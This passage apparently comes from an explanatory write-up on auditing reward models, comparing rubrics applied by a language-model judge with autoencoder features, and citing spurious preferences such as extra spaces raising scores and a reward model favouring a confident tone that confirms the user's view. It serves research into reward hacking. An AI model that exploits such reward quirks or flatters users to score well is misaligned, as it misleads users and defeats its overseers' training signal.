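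A rubric explains a reward model's choices but not how the network makes them, so it can't separate two properties that always occur together in the test pairs. Where the rubric is vague, the verdict depends on the tendencies of the language model that applies it as a judge. For the experts' reward model, early rubrics contained elaborate caps and overrides, but later, more accurate ones dropped most of these and left the judge to combine the criteria. The rubrics became simpler partly because the judge was making more of the decision. A rubric is also unlikely to mention something as odd as the extra spaces that raised Skywork-V2-8B's scores on political questions.

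Features can reveal oddities of this kind, such as the GPT-J model's high scores for "Thank you. No problem!" Researchers can also test features by ablating them, but this requires access to the weights, and the features' labels are often wrong.

Researchers could use each approach to check the other. The rubric for ordinary users suggests that the reward model favours a confident tone that confirms the user's view. A researcher with access to the model's weights could write pairs of replies that differ only in that tone, test whether the score changes, and then look for features whose removal undoes the change. If they found no such features, the preference might be spread over too many features for the autoencoder to isolate.

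Neither approach has yet been shown to correct the policy's behaviour as well as the reward. Sodhi and colleagues don't know whether training a model on an edited rubric would remove an unwanted behaviour without adding a new one. Nadaf raises the same question about editing the weight vector w. Answering either question would require training one policy on the original reward and another on the repaired one, then comparing their behaviour.
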